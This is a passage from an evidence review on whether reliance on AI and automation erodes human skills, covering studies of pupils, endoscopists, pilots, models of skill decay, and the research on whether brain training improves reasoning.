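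The direction of this result is believable, but its size is harder to accept. Monthly marks fell by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put an average pupil below about 92% of the pupils who don't use AI, yet the AI users cut their total study time by only 5% or 6%. Strömberg and colleagues offer some explanations. Homework may teach more per hour than other kinds of study, and pupils who outsource their weekend assignments probably outsource other schoolwork too. Averaging marks over many subjects also narrows the spread between pupils, which makes the effect look larger. In maths alone, the fall was 0.84 standard deviations, which is still large.

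Some pupils may have lost interest in school and taken up AI at about the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who weren't using AI ever saw their marks fall by 20% or more over six months. That doesn't fully rule this out, because a bored pupil with a free chatbot on his phone is likely to use it, and would then count as an AI user. But four in five pupils took up AI, and before they did, their marks followed almost the same path as everyone else's. It would be odd if so many had lost interest just then. Another weakness is that the starting dates come from a June 2025 survey in which pupils reported when they had first used AI. Their teachers told them to check when they had registered their accounts, but nobody knows how many did.

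The drop in scores associated with AI use may be shrinking. Pupils who had used AI for five months scored about 25% lower in early 2023 and 16% lower by June 2025. But the drop was larger for stronger pupils. Scores fell 24% among the third of pupils with the best marks before using AI, and 16% among the bottom third. This is a concern if the people who will one day check AI's work are among today's best pupils, because they would be losing the most skill.

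These pupils had good reason to do their own homework, because entrance exams that they must sit without AI decide which schools and colleges will take them. Most let AI do the work anyway. They may not have realised they were learning less, since the losses came gradually and their homework marks were excellent. The Turkish students didn't think they had learned less either. The software engineers were more aware of the difference, as those without AI reported learning more than those with it.

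This is still mostly evidence that pupils failed to acquire skills. The monthly exams test recent lessons, so a pupil who does badly on the causes of a war probably never learned them.

### Losing a skill one already has

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can flag suspicious spots on the screen in real time. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared doctors' unaided performance before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. The 19 doctors had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, they had AI on some days but not others.

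In the three months before AI was introduced, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI, so the detection rate fell by about a fifth. But the samples are fairly small, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives a plausible range for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

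Margondai and colleagues summarise several objections from other researchers. The patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Some other measures, including the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, didn't fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become worse. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

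In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors with a reliable tool shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They think this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails, and they recommend regular periods of work without it. In an accompanying letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried, citing an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the image when AI was on, as though they were waiting for it to point something out. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their work to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer.

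Even if the drop was real, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that Budzyń and colleagues suggested continuous exposure to AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That seems closer to what happened with Liu's volunteers, who skipped fractions once the sidebar was gone, than to forgetting what an adenoma looks like. The distinction makes little difference to the patient, but it matters for the remedy, because a doctor who has stopped paying attention may need a second reader or a reminder more than practice.

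*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea again in Norway. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish research. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

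| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' results after AI were about the same as before it. They seem to have neither gained nor lost skill from using the tool, though three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate, a 31% fall, is outside that range, but the two studies counted different things and the Polish estimate also has a wide margin of error.

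Both could be right. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. They also worked without AI throughout the last phase, averaging around 170 colonoscopies each. If their skill had dipped at first and then recovered, the dip would barely show in the average. Of the research described here, this study comes closest to testing recovery, but it cannot distinguish doctors who lost no skill from those who lost some and quickly regained it.

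Trainees may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study used past records and compared only six doctors, so any difference could easily be due to the individual doctors rather than their training.

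### Calculators, satellite navigation and accounting software

People have had the same worry about earlier tools, of which calculators are the best studied. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of classroom research, one from 1986 that pooled 79 studies and one from 2003 that pooled 54. Pupils who used calculators became better at both calculation and problem solving. This is strong evidence that a tool can save mental effort without weakening the mind.

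The calculator evidence offers only limited reassurance about AI. A pupil with a calculator still has to read the question, decide which numbers matter and choose what to do with them, whereas a chatbot can do all of that from a photograph of the page. Margondai and colleagues make a similar point as a hypothesis. Maths teachers who hand out calculators also usually plan what pupils will do with the time they save, so calculator lessons are closer to pupils' use of the guarded tutor in Turkey than to a teenager's unsupervised use of a chatbot.

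The evidence on satellite navigation is more worrying but weaker. Margondai and colleagues cite research by Dahmani and Bohbot in which habitual users had worse spatial memory and declined more steeply over three years. Relying on directions may have weakened their ability to find their way, but people whose sense of direction is already declining also have more reason than most to use satellite navigation. Following people over time doesn't remove that problem. A related finding, once famous, was that people remember facts less well when they expect to be able to look them up, but it has repeatedly failed to replicate.

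Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied a group of accountants who had relied on an automated, non-AI accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Lenharo. This is the closest case here to what Graham and others fear, because qualified people suddenly lost a tool after years of not using the skills it replaced. But it is only one group, and the tasks were specific procedures. An accountant who forgets how to write down the value of a van may still be able to tell that a set of accounts makes no sense.

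### Minutes, months and years

Randomised experiments show that people who have just taken answers from AI do slightly to moderately worse without it in the minutes that follow. Nobody has shown that this effect outlasts the session, and in the experiment that paid participants for correct answers, they mostly just worked more slowly.

Over months, the main danger of relying on AI is that people don't learn. The effect may be smaller than the Chinese results suggest, but the Turkish experiment and the one on software engineers also found it. It depends heavily on whether people use AI to avoid thinking or to help them think, and most pupils left to themselves used it to avoid thinking. Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents to impair learning more than the chat assistant they tested, because users don't even have to work out what to ask. Among skilled adults, one study found a loss of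 skill over three months and another found none over a somewhat longer period. A modest loss among those who rely heavily on AI seems plausible but is open to reasonable doubt.

None of the experiments in this research tracked the use of generative AI over years, so the best long-term evidence comes from the accountants. It suggests that people forget procedures they haven't used for a decade. Whether judgement fades in the same way, and how soon, is easier to study in jobs where people have gone without practice for much longer than chatbots have existed, such as flying planes with autopilot.

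## How fast do unused skills fade, and how much practice keeps them?

People who stop using a skill usually lose it over months rather than days, and they can relearn it faster than they first learned it. Airline pilots who rely on automation seem to keep their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that flying requires. The minimum practice needed to keep a skill is much less clear, and a recent model that estimates it rests on weak data.

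### Measuring forgetting

To measure how fast a skill fades, researchers train people on a task, have them stop for weeks or months, and then test them again. They usually report the loss as an effect size, in standard deviations.

The second test is hard to get right because people start relearning as soon as it begins. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the example of a golfer who misses his first putt by more than two feet and then lands the rest within six inches of the hole. His average looks respectable even though he began badly out of practice. People who are out of practice may also slow down to avoid mistakes, so a test that counts only mistakes would miss their loss of skill. For reasons like these, Tatel suspects that existing research underestimates how much people forget.

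The best-known estimate of how fast unused skills fade comes from Arthur and colleagues, who combined 189 results from 53 articles in 1998. As Tatel recounts, they found almost no loss within a day of training and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more without practice. Accuracy declined more than speed. But half of the results covered gaps of a week or less, and only 2% covered gaps of more than a year, so the figure for long gaps is based on about four results.

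Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, looked only at training relevant to workplaces and found a smaller average loss (0.38). For gaps longer than a day, losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear, steady increase as the gap lengthened. No gap exceeded six months.

The newest meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), grew out of Tatel's dissertation and is much larger, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and in speed after about 13 months. These are averages over very different tasks, and nearly half of the gaps in practice in Tatel's data were still a week or shorter.

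They are also averages for skills that involve movement, such as typing or resuscitation. Tatel left out tests that people could pass by talking or ticking boxes, which would exclude most tests of finding flaws in arguments. Reasoning might fade faster, since Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones. However, their tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which people have little reason to remember. Tatel found that people generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones, perhaps because they put more effort into learning them. Neither result shows how long a trained reviewer would keep her judgement.

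### What pilots keep and what they lose

Flying combines physical and mental skills, so it allows a more direct comparison. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that those who had learned to scan the instruments and move the controls well could still do so, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was. Mengelkoch and colleagues concluded that occasional practice keeps hand-eye skills if pilots learn them well initially, but that thinking skills need more frequent practice however well pilots learn them.

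Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still hold their course, height and speed by hand, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a system that tells pilots which control movements to make) turned off. But in one of the two hand-flying conditions, they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases after an aborted landing.

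The pilots had more serious trouble navigating without the flight computer, something none of them practised. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the old radio equipment, so they hadn't forgotten how it worked. But seven were miles off the point where they should have abandoned the landing, six then failed to fly the heading printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers recorded. The others often failed to keep track of where they were and what came next.

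The researchers also switched off the system that warns of faults and made some of the instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they often didn't deal with it correctly. When the altimeter was faulty, five pilots didn't check it against the others in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings in their regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, a mental gym that repeated the same few exercises could have the same problem.

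Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep their thinking skills if they closely follow what the automation does, and lose them if they stop paying attention. That is plausible, but another explanation is that less able pilots may find it harder to concentrate. The experiment can't show how much skill the 16 pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they came to rely on automation, and the mental tasks may have been harder than the physical ones.

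Two larger studies suggest that hand control also fades. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had pilots hand-fly a difficult approach in a simulator, with uneven thrust from the engines. Their total flying hours had no significant relationship with how well they did. But pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their speed more steadily, with a correlation of 0.44 after allowing for total hours. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Ebbatson tested many such relationships, so some of the weaker ones may be due to chance, but this one probably isn't.

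Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to hand-fly an approach using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or the time since flight school did. The pilots weren't randomly assigned to routes, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, both sets of results suggest that long experience doesn't make up for a lack of recent practice.

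Casner's pilots may have looked better at hand-flying because his team counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while Ebbatson and Haslbeck measured smaller deviations. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports that 30 airline pilots fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate when they flew basic manoeuvres without automation.

### Relearning and refreshers

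Some of the earliest research on forgetting tested skills after years without practice. Tatel describes how a psychologist named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained for 11 days to compare his progress. Another psychologist, Hill, practised typing daily for five months before the First World War. He tested how quickly he could relearn it after 25 years, and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in these experiments usually couldn't match their old performance on the first few attempts, but they regained it in less time than it had originally taken to reach.

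Psychologists have two main explanations for forgetting. Either the memory of how to do something weakens with disuse, or later learning interferes with retrieving it. Under both explanations, some of the original learning can survive even when performance is poor, which would explain why relearning a skill takes less time than learning it the first time.

Fast relearning helps only people who have time to relearn. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay prepared for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers. Tatel points out that an early lapse matters little when someone is wobbling on a bicycle but may be fatal when someone needs resuscitation. A reviewer who has to decide today whether to approve an AI's work similarly lacks time to relearn the skills needed to judge it.

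*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes an example in which an organisation loses a tenth of its checking skill in each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The organisation has to start with about 37% more skill than it needs, or its staff will fall below the required level before the training helps.

Research on refreshers gives only a rough idea of how much practice would prevent such a fall. In one experiment that Tatel cites, 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying. A pass rate can exaggerate the loss, because someone who barely fails counts the same as someone who has forgotten everything, but 5% is still a poor result for skills that people may need without warning. By contrast, Boet and colleagues reported in 2011 that complex medical skills lasted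 at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator.

A little practice seems to help. Tatel found that people's accuracy faded more slowly if they had occasional chances to use the skill during the gap, including by taking an earlier test, but he found no such benefit for speed. He also cites research on military tasks, such as operating a tank's missile launcher, in which simple refresher exercises often didn't restore what soldiers had forgotten. None of these results establishes the minimum amount of practice needed, and an amount that worked for chest compressions might not work for judging a legal argument.

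The timing of practice matters as well as the amount. Murray, Horner and Göbel's *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (2025) found a small to medium benefit when people spread their mathematics practice over several sessions. In *Initial Practice Performance Moderates the Distributed Practice Effect in Complex Procedural Knowledge* (2025), primary school pupils solved problems better in the long term after spaced practice, but only if their performance in the first practice had been middling. Brief, frequent practice would probably maintain a skill better than one long course a year, though it is uncertain how much this would help an expert.

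### A model with a number in it

In simulations from *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), people who must do 20% of their tasks without AI end up with 92% more capability than people with no such requirement. The mathematics behind this result is less encouraging for maintenance practice than the figure suggests.

Let *H* be a person's capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and let *D* be the share of her tasks that she delegates to AI. Then:

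rate of change of *H* = *a*(*H* + *e*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *bHD*

The first part is learning, which happens at a rate *a* and only on the tasks she still does herself. It slows as she approaches full competence, and it is also slow when she has very little skill, because Park and colleagues assume people need some skill to gain more. The small number *e*, which they set at 0.01, lets a complete beginner start learning. The second part is forgetting, which happens at a rate *b* on the tasks she delegates.

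In the full model, *D* changes too. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. Holding *D* fixed makes it easier to see what a given amount of practice achieves. Her skill stops changing when learning and forgetting balance, which, if we ignore *e*, means that:

*aH*(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) = *bHD*

Dividing both sides by *aH*(1 − *D*) and rearranging gives the level at which her skill settles:

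*H* = 1 − (*b*/*a*) × *D*/(1 − *D*)

If the right-hand side is zero or less, her skill falls towards zero. Park and colleagues estimated *a* as 0.013 and *b* as 0.004 from international school tests. With these values, she keeps about 69% of full competence if she delegates half her work, 28% if she delegates 70%, and almost none if she delegates 80%. So requiring her to do 20% of her work unaided would save almost none of her skill, if she would otherwise delegate everything.

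Park's equation assumes that people need skill to gain skill, and this assumption accounts for much of the skill loss it predicts. If someone learns and forgets at equal rates and hands over half her work, Park's equation predicts that she ends up with no skill, while Krakauer's, which lacks the assumption, predicts that she keeps half of the maximum.

The simulations give a better result for 20% practice, an *H* of 0.305, probably in part because they assume that AI can take on only about 70% of tasks. But the simulated people start at about 0.8 and fall to 0.159 without required practice, so the rule prevents less than a quarter of their loss. The 92% improvement is relative to 0.159, not to full skill. Park and colleagues write in their introduction that such a rule would "preserve the majority of human capability", but in their simulations it takes 40% practice to keep just over half.

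The answer also depends heavily on the ratio *b*/*a*, or how fast people forget compared with how fast they learn. Park and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for *a* of 0.008 to 0.038, and their simulations use a different pair of values. The table applies the formula to these values, keeping *b* at 0.004 in the first three rows.

| Values used | *b*/*a* | *H* at 50% delegated | *H* at 70% | *H* at 80% | Skill collapses above |
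|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School tests, lowest *a* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 67% delegated |
| School tests, best estimate | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0 | 76% |
| School tests, highest *a* | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 90% |
| Simulations | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 63% |

Based on the school data, someone who does a fifth of her work unaided might keep anywhere from almost none of her skill to more than half of it.

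The school data are also a poor guide to forgetting. They cover mathematics scores in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 from PISA, an international programme that tests 15-year-olds. Each round tests a new group, so a falling score shows at most that later pupils learned less, not that anyone forgot anything. Park and colleagues also had no measure of how much mathematics pupils delegated, so they used the spread of internet access instead. They acknowledge that the pandemic, curriculum changes and other trends could have contributed to the decline.

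The estimated rate of forgetting is also implausibly low. If *b* is 0.004 a year, a person who delegated everything would take about 170 years to lose half her skill. In the newest meta-analysis, people lost half their training gains within about a year.

Park and colleagues also estimated *b* from research on Turkish students, Polish endoscopists, users of satellite navigation and airline pilots. Here they set *a* to 1 instead of measuring it, and calculated *b* with a formula that leaves out learning, so the results are not evidence about the ratio. Some of the inputs are also doubtful. They treated a correlation between satellite navigation use and spatial memory as a 30% decline, and the disputed drop in the colonoscopy study as a loss of skill. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of ability. That rate matches the six of Casner's 16 pilots who missed one heading.

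The model is probably too pessimistic about recovery. Someone whose skill has dropped to 0.3 learns no faster in it than a beginner who has just reached 0.3, which conflicts with the evidence on relearning. Park and colleagues say that a person with no skill left would need about 2,000 units of time to get back to 0.5, even with all AI removed. Solving their equation with the values they use gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. (A society might still recover more slowly than a person if nobody were left to teach the skill.)

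The equation also treats all unaided work as equally good practice, whether someone is copying figures or looking for a subtle error. Park and colleagues call for randomised trials that vary people's access to AI and track their skills over time. These trials could measure learning and forgetting for a particular skill, such as checking code, and compare ordinary work with exercises designed to be difficult.

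## Does brain training improve reasoning in general?

The evidence is mostly against brain training improving reasoning in general. People get much better at the exercises, and the gains can last for years, but in well-controlled trials healthy adults rarely get better at other kinds of reasoning. A general improvement would matter to someone who uses AI for many kinds of work, because a few exercises that strengthened memory or attention should improve everything that depends on them, and maintaining every skill separately would be tedious.

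### How n-back training works

The debate centres on an exercise called the dual n-back. A square appears somewhere on a screen while a voice reads out a letter, and a new square and letter follow every few seconds. The player presses one key if the square is where it was *n* steps earlier, and another if the letter matches the one read out *n* steps earlier.

Suppose *n* is 2 and the letters are K, R, K, T, R. She should press the key at the third letter, because K also appeared two steps earlier, but not at the fifth, because R last appeared three steps earlier. At every step she has to add the new letter, drop the oldest, keep the rest in order and avoid pressing the key just because a letter is familiar, while doing the same for the squares. In the usual, adaptive version, *n* goes up when she makes few mistakes and down when she makes many, so the task stays hard as she improves.

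The n-back exercises working memory, the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind and work with them. Psychologists expected this to raise fluid intelligence, which they often measure with matrix puzzles. Each puzzle shows a grid of patterns with one missing, and the solver has to work out the rules to pick the missing piece. If shapes rotate along the rows while their shading changes down the columns, the solver must keep several relationships in mind at once. *Enhancing Intelligence* describes the limits shared by working memory and fluid intelligence as how many items and how many relationships a person can keep in mind at once. If training raised those limits, it should help with matrix puzzles, even though they look nothing like the n-back.

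This argument depends on two claims, and either could be false. The first is that practice enlarges working memory itself, rather than just teaching tricks for the n-back, such as rehearsing the letters in groups. The second is that a larger working memory improves reasoning. People with larger working memories do tend to reason better, but that doesn't prove that training one ability will improve the other. A third factor could raise both, as age does with children's foot size and reading ability.

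### Early promise and failed replications

In 2008, Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* that practising the dual n-back improved scores on tests of fluid intelligence. Volunteers trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and gained more than comparison groups who only took the tests. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, training explained 7% of the variation in these scores. Jaeggi and colleagues also found that people who trained for longer gained more, as one would expect if the training caused the gains.

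David Moody soon raised doubts in *Can intelligence be increased by training on a task of working memory?* The group that trained for 8 days had taken a different intelligence test from the others, so the apparent effect of longer training might have come from the difference in tests. The other groups had only 10 minutes for a test designed to take 45. Its questions get progressively harder, so most people would have reached only the easier ones.

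In *Putting Brain Training to the Test* (2010), Adrian Owen and colleagues reported a far larger experiment, run with the BBC. Its 11,430 volunteers took part online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised a mixture of memory, attention and maths, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. The two training groups improved by between 0.72 and 1.63 standard deviations on the tasks they had practised, according to The Hospitalist. On the benchmark tests taken before and after, no group improved by more than 0.22, and the control group improved slightly more than the others on two of the tests. Discover pointed out that even the people who had practised reasoning did no better on the reasoning benchmark.

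Owen's volunteers were asked to train for ten minutes a day, three days a week, so some probably did little more than three hours in total, while Jaeggi's most diligent group did about eight. But the people in Owen's experiment who did more sessions gained no more on the benchmarks, which is evidence against the objection that they didn't train enough.

Two trials in 2013 used more training. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, young adults did 20 sessions of the adaptive dual n-back, and a matched group did 20 sessions of a visual attention exercise. Both groups improved substantially at their own task and kept the improvement for at least six months. Neither improved on any other test, including other tests of working memory, so the trial did not support the first step in the argument for n-back training, which is that it improves working memory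 in general. In *No Evidence of Intelligence Improvement After Working Memory Training*, Redick and colleagues also gave people 20 sessions of the dual n-back, compared them with a group who practiced visual search, and found no transfer to any of their tests.

Those volunteers were all young, and people whose abilities have begun to decline might benefit more. Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016), in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, tested five weeks of dual n-back training on 57 people aged 30 to 60 and found no improvement in working memory, speed or fluid intelligence.

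### The control group problem

The main difference between Jaeggi's experiment and the later ones was what the comparison group did. Suppose a company tests the reasoning of 100 people, gives half of them its app for a month, sends the other half home, and then tests everyone again. People usually do better the second time they take a test, so the company can subtract the improvement in the group sent home from the improvement in the group that used the app. Researchers call the group sent home a passive control group.

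The app users expect a month of training to make them cleverer, so they may try harder on the second test. People in a passive control group have no such reason to try harder, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of training from the effect of expectation. To address this, an active control group spends the month on another engaging activity that shouldn't improve reasoning much.

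Foroughi and colleagues showed how much expectations might inflate the gains from brain training in *Placebo Effects in Cognitive Training* (2016). They recruited students with two flyers, one advertising brain training and cognitive enhancement, the other asking for participants in a study. Everyone then did one hour of n-back. Students who had answered the first flyer gained the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, while the others gained nothing. An hour of practice is very unlikely to have caused that gain. However, there were only 50 students, and they chose which flyer to answer, so the two groups may have differed in more than their expectations.

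Reviews that pool many trials find the same pattern. *Is Working Memory Training Effective?* (Melby-Lervåg and Hulme, 2013) found that training improved nonverbal reasoning by between 0.23 and 0.56 standard deviations (95% confidence interval) compared with passive controls. Compared with active controls, the estimated effect was about zero (−0.24 to 0.22). In 2016, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme pooled 145 comparisons and again found no convincing benefit for reasoning when the control group was active.

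Supporters of n-back training can reasonably reply that expectation doesn't explain the gains. Au and colleagues pooled 20 studies in 2015 and found a small average gain in fluid intelligence, with an effect size of 0.24. They too found weaker results in studies with active controls, but said this wasn't because active controls had improved more than passive ones. If expectation were responsible, it would probably also raise the scores of people doing a convincing substitute. Still, the weaker results in the more careful studies count against the training.

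*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* found that people who did the n-back gained no more than people who did a substitute activity or people who did no training. The substitute activity may itself improve reasoning, which would hide the benefit of the n-back in the first comparison but not in the second.

Training may also help some people and not others, which averages would conceal. *Enhancing Intelligence* reports that people's progress on the n-back was correlated with their reasoning ability, but people who reason well may simply learn the n-back faster. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), by Sala, Gobet and colleagues, looked for such differences by pooling earlier meta-analyses, including some on chess and music lessons. Working memory training improved performance on other memory tasks. But after correcting for placebo effects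 and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the researchers found that the average effect on reasoning and other distant abilities was zero and did not vary between programmes or age groups.

### Commercial programmes

Companies were selling brain training long before researchers had settled whether it improves reasoning in general. Lumosity, one of the best known, offered 40 games for $14.95 a month and told customers that playing for 10 to 15 minutes, three or four times a week, could help them reach their "full potential in every aspect of life". In 2014, more than 70 neurologists and psychologists criticised the industry's "frequently exaggerated" advertising, according to Associated Press' *Lumosity to pay $2M to settle deceptive ad allegations* (2016).

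The US Federal Trade Commission then accused Lumosity's owner, Lumos Labs, of deceiving customers by claiming that its games improved performance at work and school and protected against dementia. The commission also alleged that the company had solicited some testimonials through prize contests without telling customers. In January 2016, Lumos Labs agreed to pay $2 million, and a $50 million judgment was suspended because the company couldn't afford to pay it. The settlement requires the company to have reliable evidence before it makes such claims again.

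The company did have some evidence. In *Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training* (2015), Hardy, Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned thousands of people to Lumosity or to online crosswords. After ten weeks, the Lumosity group had improved more on a set of cognitive tests, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The trial's size and active control group make it better evidence than most small trials. But *Computerized Cognitive Training by Healthy Older and Younger Adults*, a reanalysis of the data, explains that the participants had already registered for Lumosity's free version. People who had signed up for brain training and were given crosswords may well have guessed that they were in the control group. Several of the trial's researchers worked for Lumos Labs, and one, Michael Scanlon, was a co-founder whom the FTC named in its case.

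In *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* (2016), Simons and colleagues reviewed the studies that companies and other supporters cited as evidence that the programs work. They found extensive evidence that training improves performance on the trained tasks, less evidence that it improves performance on similar tasks, and little evidence that it helps with dissimilar tasks or in everyday life.

More recent research has found similar results. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, a trial published in 2025, gave 103 healthy older adults either a commercial app or another activity for three months. The app users improved on every task they had trained, but they did not improve more than the control group on any of the other tests.

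Results outside the laboratory are similar, though weaker evidence. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training* (Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer, 2019) used data from 60,222 people and found that those who did brain training had no advantage in working memory, reasoning or verbal ability. People may take up brain training because they are worried about their memory, in which case equal scores could hide a benefit.

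Some results for older people are more favourable. *brain training improved thinking memory and attention in older people*, a summary from NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research, describes a 2024 trial of online training and cites an earlier trial in which the same tool seemed to help with daily life. *Predictors of activities of daily living in heathy older adults* (Roheger, Kalbe and colleagues, 2021) compared online reasoning training and general training with no training, so it could not rule out the effect of participants' expectations.

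### The ACTIVE trial

ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly) is the largest and longest test of whether training helps older people. In 1998 and 1999, researchers in six American metropolitan areas recruited 2,802 people aged 65 and over who lived independently, and randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of training or to no training.

The training took ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes, in small groups, over five or six weeks. The memory group learned techniques for remembering word lists and texts. The reasoning group learned to find the pattern in a series, such as a c e g i, and say what comes next. The speed group practiced identifying objects that flashed on a computer screen for shorter and shorter periods, and later searching for two things at once. Some who completed the initial training received up to four booster sessions after about one year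 and again after three.

The table gives five-year effects from *Long-term Effects of Cognitive Training on Everyday Functional Outcomes in Older Adults* (Willis, Tennstedt and colleagues) and ten-year effects from *Ten-Year Effects of the ACTIVE Cognitive Training Trial on Cognition* (Rebok, Ball and colleagues, 2014). The researchers divided each effect by the variation in each person's own scores rather than the spread between people, so these figures aren't exactly comparable with other effect sizes.

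| Training | Trained ability, 5 years | Trained ability, 10 years | Self-reported daily tasks, 5 years | Self-reported daily tasks, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.23 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.48 |
| Reasoning | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Speed | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.36 |

These gains lasted impressively long for a few weeks' training. After ten years, 74% of the reasoning group did about as well as or better than they had at the start on the reasoning tests, compared with 62% of the untrained group. Regular testing may have helped the reasoning group remember what they had learned, but the untrained group took the same tests.

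But the reasoning gain was narrow. Two of the three reasoning tests asked people to continue a series of letters or words, which is what they had practised. On a combined scale of 0 to 75, the reasoning group had gained 8.1 points after five years and the untrained group 5.2. The untrained group improved even though its average age was almost 80, which shows how much practice at taking a test can help. The training had no detectable effect on memory and a small effect (0.15) on speed.

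The reasoning training also failed to improve practical reasoning. Willis and colleagues tested people on everyday problems, such as finding information on a medicine label or making change. The reasoning group did no better than people with no training, although they had spent a tenth of their session time applying the strategies to everyday problems such as reading a bus timetable. They still did no better after ten years.

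Yet the reasoning group reported less difficulty with shopping, cooking and managing money. They may have been right, since an office test can miss things that matter at home. But participants knew whether they had been trained, so optimism could account for the difference. Willis and colleagues acknowledge this, although they say that earlier studies found no difference between control groups with and without social contact. It is suspicious that memory training produced the largest reported benefit at ten years, when its effect on memory had disappeared. Rebok and colleagues suggest that early improvements in thinking could help in daily life years later, perhaps by keeping people more active.

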